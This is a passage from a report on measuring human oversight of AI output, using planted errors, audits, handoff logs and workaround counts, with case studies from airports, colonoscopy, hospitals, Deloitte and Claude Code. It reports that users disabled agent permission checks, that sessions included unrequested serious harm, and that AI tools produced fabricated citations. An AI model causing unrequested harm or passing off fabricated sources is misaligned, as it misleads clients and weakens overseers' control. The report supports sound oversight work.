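The best source of realistic faults is the AI's own record, such as drafts that led to successful appeals. But that record contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, which may be easier to catch. The insurer can check this by comparing the planted-error results with its audits. If reviewers catch 80% of planted faults but, by the audits' estimate, only 41% of the AI's own errors, the planted faults are too easy. The catch rate for planted faults could then stay at 80% while reviewers missed more real errors.

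A draft with a planted error has to look like any other draft in the queue. Reviewers will soon notice if every fake claim comes from a customer with no earlier correspondence. They also talk to each other, so a memorable error may work only once. The insurer can tell staff that it plants errors without telling them which drafts contain one.

The test should not harm anyone. The claims software has to hold every planted draft after the reviewer's decision, so that no letter or payment goes out. If the insurer plants an error in a real customer's claim, it also has to send that customer the correct decision without delay.

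The insurer needs to set the scoring rules before the test. If a reviewer rewrites the greeting in a planted draft but leaves a wrong sum unchanged, the log records an override even though the error got through. A reviewer who refers the draft to a senior colleague has stopped the error, even without identifying it.

Planting more errors lets the insurer measure the catch rate more precisely, but planting too many can change how reviewers behave, which is what the insurer wants to measure.

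### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every planted error, so the insurer also has to know how often reviewers reject correct drafts. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, uses both rates to separate a reviewer's sensitivity from their threshold. Sensitivity is how well they can tell incorrect drafts from correct ones, and the threshold is how suspicious they have to be before they object.

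Imagine that every draft arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Among correct drafts, suspicion averages 0 and varies with a standard deviation of 1. Among wrong drafts it varies by the same amount around a higher average, and the distance between the two averages is the sensitivity. The theory assumes that both sets of values follow a normal curve, which gives the formula:

sensitivity = z(*c*) − z(*f*)

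Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The insurer's catch rate of 80% gives a z of 0.8, and its false override rate of 2% gives a z of −2.1, so sensitivity is 2.9. The threshold is at 2.1, the level that only 2% of correct drafts exceed.

The catch rate could then fall to 41% because reviewers had become more reluctant to object, or because they had become worse at recognising errors:

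| | Start | Higher threshold | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Threshold | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 41% | 41% |
| False override rate | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Needless changes per day | 22 | 1 | 22 |

Planted errors alone would give the same result in the last two columns. The insurer can distinguish the two cases by the false override rate, which it can estimate by auditing overrides. If false overrides have almost disappeared, reviewers can probably still recognise errors but have stopped acting on weaker suspicions, perhaps because a manager complained about delays. If false overrides are as common as before, reviewers may have lost skill or no longer be looking in the right places.

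The theory assumes that people examine every case. Suppose that reviewers approved 49% of drafts unread and reviewed the rest as well as before. Their catch rate would be 41% and their false override rate 1%, and the formula would give a sensitivity of 2.1. A manager could mistake this for a loss of skill and send them for training. Review times would help to reveal that they had approved drafts without reading them.

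### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted errors in routine work for many years. Security officers look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of baggage, but almost never see a real bomb. A system called threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray of a threat into the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer detects it, and gives the officer feedback.

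Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require threat image projection. Under EU rules, many airports use the hit rate, the share of projected threats that an officer detects, to decide who needs retraining. Officers who score below the minimum must pass an image test before they resume screening. The average hit rate at the European airport in the study was 88%.

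The researchers asked 51 officers from that airport to judge 600 projected images, with at least 12 officers rating each one. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse.

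This casts doubt on the 88%, because if officers detected 98% of the unrealistic images, they must have detected only about 83% of the others. Riz à Porta and colleagues also cite an ethnographic study by Bassetti in which officers recognised some projected images because they looked artificial. An officer who learns to look for these signs could score well without becoming better at finding real weapons.

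The problem was concentrated in images of loose items in a tray, where 65% of the projected threats looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected onto a bag or suitcase. An airport could therefore get a more trustworthy hit rate by using only the bag and suitcase images. The insurer could likewise ask a few experienced reviewers to judge its planted drafts after the test, then discard the kinds that look fake.

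### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues established this in a visual search experiment. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are even rarer in many professional searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers among every 1,000 women.

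Experience doesn't protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which radiologists and airport officers showed much the same pattern as novices. It also reports a consistent finding that the effect comes mainly from a higher threshold for objecting, with little change in sensitivity. People who expect to find nothing need more evidence before they object, and they may also stop searching sooner.

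Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. They recorded how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, telling people to object more readily would achieve little, because inattentive reviewers don't suspect anything is wrong.

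The rarity effect means that human reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. This makes the earlier example of reviewers who relaxed after the AI improved plausible even if nobody becomes lazy. However, most of the research is on visual search, which is a different task from reading a claims decision.

Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which can distort the test. Suppose the insurer's AI made one error in every 500 drafts, or 2.4 a day. Planting 12 more a day would raise the share of wrong drafts from 0.2% to about 1.2%, and reviewers would see five planted errors for every real one. Seeing errors more often might well lead them to catch more of both kinds. The measured catch rate would then be accurate while the planting continued, but higher than the actual rate after it stopped.

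Airports make use of this effect through threat image projection, which is partly meant to make threats less rare. But the evidence that planted targets help people catch real ones is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which detection of rare targets improved only when they inserted short periods in which targets were common and gave people feedback on their answers. This also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

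Feedback can make people either more or less willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback, probably because it taught them how rare the targets were. Feedback during periods with many targets made people more willing to report them. An insurer that tells reviewers about every planted error they miss may therefore make them more suspicious. That could be welcome, but the test would then be changing reviewers' behavior as well as measuring it.

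People can also become more careful when they know they are being tested. The GitHub review study by Bodkin and colleagues cites research by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A two-week test that everyone knows about will probably overestimate the usual catch rate. Planting errors at a low, constant rate avoids this problem because any extra care becomes part of how the office normally works.

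### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic used a planted error to test people who approve an AI agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was presented to them as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

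Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The decline could be a rarity effect, since each safe prompt gives users more reason to expect the next one to be safe. Fatigue and drifting attention could also cause it. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50 of them, part of the decline may come from differences between the testers.

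Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused safe commands. Without this false override rate, readers cannot tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and approved the command anyway. They were working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so some may have approved the command because they assumed that nothing there could do real damage. A developer whose own files were at risk might take more care. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually encourages care, and the danger was meant to be obvious.

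Participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* had a catch rate of 45.0% with a conventional prompt, much higher than that of Anthropic's testers. But half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The rarity of dangerous commands may explain some of the difference, although the tasks and participants also differed.

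Anthropic had an interest in a low catch rate, because it used the experiment to support its switch to fewer permission prompts. It reported that the automated check replacing them blocked 89% of the same commands. Outside researchers would have to repeat the experiment with developers working on their own projects to establish a catch rate for ordinary use. The result is still a good reason for an organisation to test its own staff this way, because approval logs would not have shown that the catch rate was so low.

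If the insurer planted errors only in the first hour of the day, it could greatly overestimate the catch rate for the rest of the shift. It should spread the errors across the day and compare catch rates by hour.

### Doctors working without the AI

Planted errors show how reviewers perform when they can see the AI's answer. Another test is to have them decide cases without the AI. Reviewers who can no longer do this have little basis for disagreeing with the AI, and the organisation can't rely on them if the AI fails.

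The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The tool was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction so that doctors could get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

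| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who regularly work with AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

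The rates on days with AI (25.3%) and days without it (22.4%) were both lower than the rate before the tool was introduced. A hospital that compared only these two rates, without the earlier baseline, would have missed the decline and concluded that the tool was helping.

But the detection rate with AI on suggests that something besides lost skill was involved. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the rate with AI might have risen to about 36%, but it was below the original 28.4%. A change in patients or working conditions could have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

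Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. In reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this increase in workload, rather than the AI, might explain the result. Hurried doctors may spend less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

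The detection rate also depends on how many patients have an adenoma, not only on the doctor's ability to find them, much as the override rate depends on both the AI error rate and the catch rate. In this study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger patients. Adjusting for age and sex helps, but other differences between patients may remain. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good period before the tool arrived could explain some of this.

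### A trial that found no decline

A later trial in Norway followed doctors before, during and after a period with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

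The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also imprecise. Its confidence interval is compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 31% after AI was removed, so it doesn't rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one.

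Longer-term evidence is reassuring but hard to interpret. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over that time, which could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study and called it an early signal.

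An insurer can design a cleaner test than either study because it can choose the cases. In the monthly test proposed earlier, reviewers decide 200 claims with the AI's drafts hidden. If senior assessors have already agreed on the answers, and each month's set has the same mix of simple and complex claims, a change in the result can't come from a change in customers. The insurer should run the test before it introduces the AI, since it can't measure that baseline later. It should also keep testing while reviewers use the AI every day, because the Norwegian design measures what remains after people stop using AI.

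If reviewers decide claims well without the AI but miss planted errors, they still have the skill but are probably not applying it to the drafts. If they get worse at both, they are more likely to have lost the skill. A decline in unaided work alone may be an early warning, since reviewers might still catch obvious faults in a draft while becoming less able to decide claims themselves.

### Drills without the AI

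An organisation may be unable to work without its AI even if its reviewers score well individually. A fallback drill tests whether it can by switching the AI off for a period and having staff do the whole job by hand. Suppose the insurer's reviewers need nine minutes to decide a claim from scratch. In their combined 60 hours a day, they could decide 400 claims, so a day without the AI would leave 800 of the usual 1,200 undecided. Fallback plans that rely on staff processing claims manually may not include this calculation.

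Repeated drills can also show whether staff are losing their ability to work without the AI. The insurer could record how long staff take to reach a steady pace, how many claims they then decide per hour, and how many decisions are wrong. If the same team needed 30 minutes to reach a steady pace in January and two hours in July, it would be losing that ability, even if daily operations looked normal. A tabletop discussion is cheaper than a live drill and can expose missing instructions, but it can't show how fast people work.

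Drills have to be safe, so a hospital or chemical plant may have to use a simulator, whereas the insurer can delay non-urgent claims for half a day. If managers announce the date well in advance, staff can practise, and the result will be better than it would be in a real failure.

### Asking people to explain the work

Some AI-produced work can't be checked against a known correct answer. An engineer who approves a large piece of AI-written software can't redo it by hand as a test, and a planted fault would test the review of only one small part. For such work, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible explain the work to an auditor without help from AI. They designed the method for leading AI companies, where AI writes much of the code used to develop new models.

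An audit has several steps:

1. An auditor with expert knowledge chooses a piece of work, either at random or because there are signs that nobody reviewed it properly.
2. The auditor studies the work without notifying the people responsible.
3. They receive short notice of a meeting, so that they have little time to learn what they should already know.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to an oral examination, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
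5. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

Different people may answer different questions, but somebody has to understand each important part. They are judged on what they understood when they approved the work, and nobody has to explain what the whole field does not yet understand, such as why a model behaves as it does. Lin and colleagues had earlier proposed regular unaided checks of understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues add a procedure and consequences for failing.

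The method could detect when a person has read the work without understanding it, which coverage, comments and review time all miss. But its result depends on the auditor's judgement. A confident speaker may do better than a careful one, and two auditors may grade the same answers differently. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to compare their standards and to allow for anxiety and language difficulties. They also want companies not to punish individuals, partly to give people less reason to cheat. A team could still prepare for likely questions, although follow-up questions make this harder.

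Someone who understands a piece of work can also miss a fault in it, as when an engineer explains the design perfectly but overlooks one wrong line. The method would need adjusting for the claims office, because a reviewer who handles 120 drafts a day won't remember most of them. An auditor could pick a draft that the reviewer approved within the last hour and ask why the decision was right, letting the reviewer see the claimant's documents but not the AI's explanation.

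Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method has not been tried in the real world and that its grading criteria are immature. They recommend a pilot in which a failed audit would not oblige the company to stop work. A pilot could also include planted faults in the same teams' work, to test whether people who explain the work well are better at catching its errors.

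## Unverified handoffs and workarounds

Planted errors and review times help an organisation judge how well people check the drafts they handle, but these measures can miss drafts that nobody checks. An organisation can look for those by counting unverified handoffs, where AI output goes to the next step without a check, and workarounds, where people bypass a control that is still in force.

### Counting unverified handoffs

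An unverified handoff is an AI output that passes to the next person, team or system with no check of its content. The measure is:

unverified handoff rate = outputs passed on without a recorded content check ÷ all outputs passed on

The insurer can calculate this for each point where work changes hands, but only if its log holds enough detail:

- an identifier that stays with the output from start to finish and marks it as AI work
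- who passed it on, who received it, and when
- who checked the content before it moved on, what they compared it with, and what they found
- which version they checked, so that a draft the AI later rewrites doesn't keep its old approval

Many checks don't test whether the content is correct, so it matters what the checker compared the output with. Software can confirm that a payment field contains a number, and a colleague can correct the spelling, but neither check shows that the claimant is owed the money. If a second AI checks the draft, the insurer should record that separately, because the two systems may make the same mistakes.

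People sometimes read a draft and forget to log the check, so a missing record doesn't always mean the check was skipped. They can also tick the box without reading the draft. The insurer could estimate how often each error happens by watching a small sample of handoffs.

The log is harder to keep when work leaves the organisation. The insurer can make all the AI agents it runs in its claims process write to one log, but when one of them sends a repair estimate to a garage's agent, each firm may assume that the other checked the figures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

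### Four checks in a row

Suppose four people must each check every claims decision in turn: a reviewer, a team leader, a payments clerk and the person who sends the letter. If each does the check 90% of the time, independently of the others, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%, of decisions go unchecked. With 1,200 drafts a day, that is about one draft every eight working days.

If each of the four people does the check only 70% of the time, the share of drafts that no one checks is 0.3 to the fourth power, or 0.81%, which is almost ten drafts a day. Each person skips three times as many checks as before, but the number of unchecked drafts rises 81-fold because the increases multiply.

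These figures depend on people skipping checks independently, which is unlikely. A backlog puts pressure on all four people at once, and each may skip a check because the other three are supposed to look at the same draft. Suppose each person checks 96% of drafts in normal conditions but only 36% during a rush. If 10% of drafts arrive during a rush, each person still checks 90% overall, but the chance that all four skip a rushed draft is 0.64⁴, or about 17%.

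| | Each check done 90% of the time | Each check done 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified handoff rate at each stage | 10% | 30% |
| Drafts with no check, if people skip independently | 0.01% (0.12 a day) | 0.81% (10 a day) |
| Drafts with no check, if rushes cause most skipping | 1.7% (20 a day) | 7.3% (87 a day) |

In the last row, the rate falls from 90% to 70% because 43% of drafts now arrive in a rush. The calculation that assumes independence greatly understates the number of unchecked drafts in both columns. It also overstates the increase, which is about fourfold when rushes cause most of the skipping. With an AI error rate of 10%, the 87 unchecked drafts would include about nine wrong decisions a day.

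Each team's monthly completion rate doesn't show whether people are skipping the same drafts or different ones, so the insurer has to follow individual drafts through all four stages and count those that nobody checked. If every team reports 90% but 20 drafts a day go unchecked at every stage, a shared pressure is probably responsible, and the drafts' arrival times may help identify it.

### Surveys of unchecked use

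Most organisations don't keep logs like this, so much of the evidence on unchecked AI output comes from surveys. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Melbourne survey in which 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. In the same survey, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

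Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the work, but the university team conducted it independently. The survey's 66% is a share of people, not outputs, so it does not measure the rate of unverified handoffs. The equivalent figure for the insurer's office would be 100% if each of its ten reviewers passed on one unread draft a year. It would be only 10% if one reviewer passed on half of their 120 daily drafts unread and the others read everything, even though 60 unread drafts would go out each day.

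People may also understate behaviour that makes them look careless, and Gillespie and colleagues think their survey may underreport the problem even though it was anonymous. Other respondents may not remember, or may believe that a quick glance counts as evaluation. Some unchecked use is harmless, such as accepting an AI's suggested title for a meeting.

The survey also gives a reason not to treat training records as evidence that employees check AI output. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. They were also more likely to say they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%). Training may give people the confidence to skip checks, or help them recognise and admit skipping them.

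An organisation could repeat the same anonymous questions every few months and look for changes in the answers. It would learn more by asking people how many they had checked of the last ten AI outputs they passed on, because the answers would give a rough share of outputs that get checked. Logs are better still where they exist, as they do for code review on GitHub.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

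In the Australian part of the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey (2025), 57% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy. A well-documented Australian case shows how such output can pass through several organisations while people check something else.

Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to review the department's system for enforcing jobseekers' obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Newsday (2025) reports that the government paid 440,000 Australian dollars for it, and that it contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment and references to nonexistent academic papers.

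Deloitte later acknowledged that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. Letters from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that the department had approved AI for a different purpose, analysing computer code. Deloitte also admitted that it had not followed its own policy on telling the client about AI use. The department therefore had no reason to treat the citations as AI output, and a log of AI handoffs would have omitted them.

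The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did look at the footnotes. Emails it released show that an official sent Deloitte 12 corrections on 1 July, three days before delivery. Nine were for broken links, most of them caused by a stray space in the web address, and three were for page numbers. None of the corrections concerned whether the sources existed. Deloitte was then to deal with edits and formatting, remove the draft watermark and deliver the report.

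The errors passed from the AI tools to Deloitte's staff, then to the department, and then to the public. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, drew attention to them. In August a journalist sent the department a list of problems, including two books whose supposed author had confirmed that neither existed.

Someone had read those footnotes closely enough to spot a stray space. With a log entry of "footnotes reviewed", the handoff would have counted as verified, so the log has to record what the checker compared the content with.

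A small check of the content would probably have found faults. In a later table of 45 citations, included in the released papers, a checker marked 13 for review. Some faults were minor, such as a wrong date, but the checker could not find the source for four of the citations. Someone who looked up ten of the 45 at random before publication would have had about a 98% chance of picking at least one of the 13, and about a 65% chance of picking at least one of those four.

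Deloitte corrected the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) after a review under Deloitte's chief risk officer, and said the findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The corrected version needed further changes, and the current text dates from February 2026. One case can't show how often this happens, but many similar errors may go unnoticed, since it took a specialist who knew the literature to find these.

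### Workarounds in hospital barcode systems

A workaround gets work done by bypassing a control that is still formally in force. The most useful model for counting workarounds comes from hospitals. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied a system designed to stop nurses giving a patient the wrong drug. The nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer warns if they don't match.

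The researchers found 15 types of workaround at five American hospitals. In seven types, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. In one, they did steps out of order, recording a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved unauthorised steps. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs and carts or carried them on belt rings so that they could scan without going to the bedside. Some scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package, and some muted the alarms.

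Koppel and colleagues linked these workarounds to 31 causes, which they grouped by source into technology, task, organisation, patient and physical surroundings. Scanner batteries died, computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, and patients chewed their wristbands. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it.

No single method would have found all of this. The researchers:

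1. watched nurses giving medicines and followed them through their work
2. interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers
3. took part in staff meetings about the system
4. joined a hospital team that mapped the steps of the process and how each could fail
5. analysed a month of records of nurses overriding the system, covering more than 300,000 doses

They also compared each practice with hospital policy to confirm that it really was a workaround.

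The computer records contributed evidence for only three of the 15 types of workaround, while direct observation contributed evidence for 13. If a nurse scans a copy of a wristband in the corridor, for example, the computer records a successful scan. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines, but the reasons they entered were often vague. For about 24,600 of the 31,772 medicine overrides, nurses reported only that the barcode would not scan, without identifying whether the barcode or the scanner was at fault.

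Koppel and colleagues did not estimate how often each workaround occurred, but a later Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, counted them. Van der Veen and colleagues used disguised observation at four hospitals between 2014 and 2016, so nurses did not know what the observers were recording. The observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%), according to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review of research on medication errors.

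This figure and the 10.3% override rate come from different hospitals and measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the records missed. But an organisation that relies on its override log could easily underestimate how often people bypass a control.

The insurer could copy this approach on a smaller scale. An observer might notice that reviewers open all the claimant's documents in one click and close them unread, which would make the share of approvals with documents opened misleadingly high. The insurer could then search the software's records for documents opened and closed within a second, and count them every week.

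### Pre-approved commands

In AI coding tools, people can bypass a check by changing a setting, which leaves a clear record. For example, a Claude Code user can write a rule that approves some commands in advance, or switch off permission checks for a whole session.

Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about commands. According to the same report, 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

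Many of the rules were broad. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because such a program can do almost anything on the computer. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, but if they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of active users had a broad rule.

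These figures are easier to interpret than an approval rate, because a user who writes a rule has certainly arranged not to be asked. Part of the increase, which looks alarmingly fast, may be an effect of the measure, because a rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it. If 5% of the users without a rule wrote one each month and nobody deleted any, the share with a rule would keep rising even though behaviour had not changed. The 62% figure has the same problem because it counts anyone who has ever bypassed a check.

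The share of sessions that start with the checks off is a better indicator of current practice, and it can fall as well as rise. Anthropic reported only one value, so readers can't tell whether it was increasing. An organisation with access to its own settings could also track the share of new users who write a broad rule in their first month, and the share of commands that run without approval.

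None of these measures can distinguish a session on an isolated test machine, where mistakes do little damage, from one that can delete a company's customer records. The organisation needs to record where each session ran and what the agent could reach.

Anthropic published these figures, like its approval rates, in support of auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, so both need outside confirmation.

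### Unsanctioned AI tools

Employees can also bypass an organisation's controls by using unapproved AI tools. Company logs may miss this, especially if employees use their own phones. In the Melbourne survey, which also comes from a source that doesn't sell the tools, about half of the employees who used AI had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

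Such uploads were most common where people reported that their employer banned generative AI:

| Employer's policy on generative AI, according to the employee | Share of employees reporting such uploads |
|---|---|
| Banned | 67% |
| Allowed under a policy | 56% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but the figures cover only employees who use AI, and those who use it despite a ban may already be the most willing to break rules. Suppose 10% of staff use AI at a company that bans it, and 60% do at a company with no policy. At the survey's rates, about 7% of all staff at the first company would have uploaded such material, compared with 20% at the second. The ban could reduce uploads even though the remaining users are more likely to upload the material. Companies with the most sensitive data may also be the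 most likely to introduce a ban.

In the survey, 63% said they had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, while 47% said they had themselves used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate. People may be more honest about others, but several employees could be describing the same colleague, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

Concealment also affects the count of unverified handoffs. Over half of the employees (57%) had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own work. If a reviewer pastes a claim into a public chatbot and copies the answer into the file, the insurer's log will record a human decision. The measured rate of unverified handoffs could then fall as more people used unapproved tools. An anonymous survey and a count of visits to AI websites from office computers would each reveal part of this hidden use.

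### Lost margin or a bad control

A workaround may mean that people have stopped taking a risk seriously, or that they have adapted sensibly to a control that doesn't work. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* quotes Kobayashi and colleagues' neutral definition of workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". Koppel and colleagues concluded that a workaround may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. A nurse who gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan it may be making the right decision.

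Some evidence suggests that the control is at fault when people work around it. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and other qualitative research, found that poor fit between the technology and clinical work could easily undermine the benefits of scanning. At the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, changes to equipment and hospital policy reduced several workarounds. If a workaround stops when the hospital replaces the batteries, carelessness probably didn't cause it. Anthropic gives a similar example from software, saying that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with permission prompts was pushing its engineers to bypass them entirely.

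But an inconvenient control can still prevent harm. In one year, the barcode systems at four of the hospitals gave 23,828 mismatch warnings that apparently led staff to change what they were doing, or almost four for every 1,000 scans. Even if staff had good reasons to bypass the scanner, they would lose about four such warnings for every 1,000 scans they skipped in similar circumstances.

The loss of safety margin depends on how many errors the control would have caught:

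extra errors that get through = outputs that bypass the check × *e* × *c*

Suppose the insurer's reviewers find a way to send out 120 AI drafts a day without review. If 10% of the drafts are wrong and review would have caught 80% of those, about ten more wrong decisions go out each day. If review would have caught only 41%, the workaround adds about five. The increase is smaller only because the weaker review was already missing most errors.

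The number of errors a workaround adds also depends on which claims bypass the check. If the 120 drafts are all for simple claims, where 6% of drafts are wrong, the workaround adds about six wrong decisions a day, assuming the check would have caught errors at its original rate. If they are all for complex claims, where 30% are wrong, it adds about 29. A count of workarounds is therefore much more informative if the insurer breaks it down by claim type and audits some of the drafts that skipped the check.

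Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that the old permission prompts were a weak control. However, an AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different tasks because users chose which mode to work in. The comparison also excludes sessions with no checks, so it isn't evidence that users who switched the prompts off were safe.

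Managers can learn which explanation fits by asking people why they bypass a control and then fixing the obstacle they describe. In the meantime, they should treat the safety margin as reduced, because a patient still goes without the check even when a nurse has a good reason for not scanning a torn barcode.

### When reports fall

Organisations often learn about workarounds from staff reports, so they can mistake a fall in reports for an improvement when staff have only stopped regarding the practice as worth reporting. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which nurses avoided the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

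Suppose the insurer requires reviewers to report any draft they approve in a batch. In January they approve 60 drafts a day this way and report a quarter of them, or 15. By July they approve 480 a day this way, but everyone does it and they report only one in 100, or about five. Reports have fallen by two-thirds while batch approvals have grown eightfold. The insurer could discover this by comparing the reports with an independent count, such as the number of approvals with identical timestamps.

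The count can also fall because managers change the rule. If the insurer officially permits batch approval in August, the number of breaches immediately drops to zero, although reviewers still read none of those drafts. Koppel and colleagues acknowledged that their own count may have missed workarounds that had become accepted as "best practices" before the researchers arrived. Cook and Rasmussen described the same process, in which hospitals move the line that marks acceptable risk.

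To avoid this, the insurer should count drafts that nobody read, whether or not the current rules allow it. The same applies to a company whose developers use Claude Code. Since August 2026, most new sessions outside large-company plans have started in auto mode by default, so working without approving each action is no longer a workaround in those sessions. A company that counts only breaches may record far fewer after the switch. If it counts actions that no person approved, it will probably see an increase, and it can report separately how many of those actions the automated check examined.

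## Telling drift from chance

Every measure of human checking varies by chance. Reviewers who miss 20% of planted errors on average may miss none of ten one week and four of ten the next, without any change in how well they check. An organisation therefore needs a rule for deciding when a change is too large, or has lasted too long, to be chance. A good rule detects real drift quickly and rarely raises false alarms, but improving one of these usually makes the other worse.

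### Why accident counts are too slow

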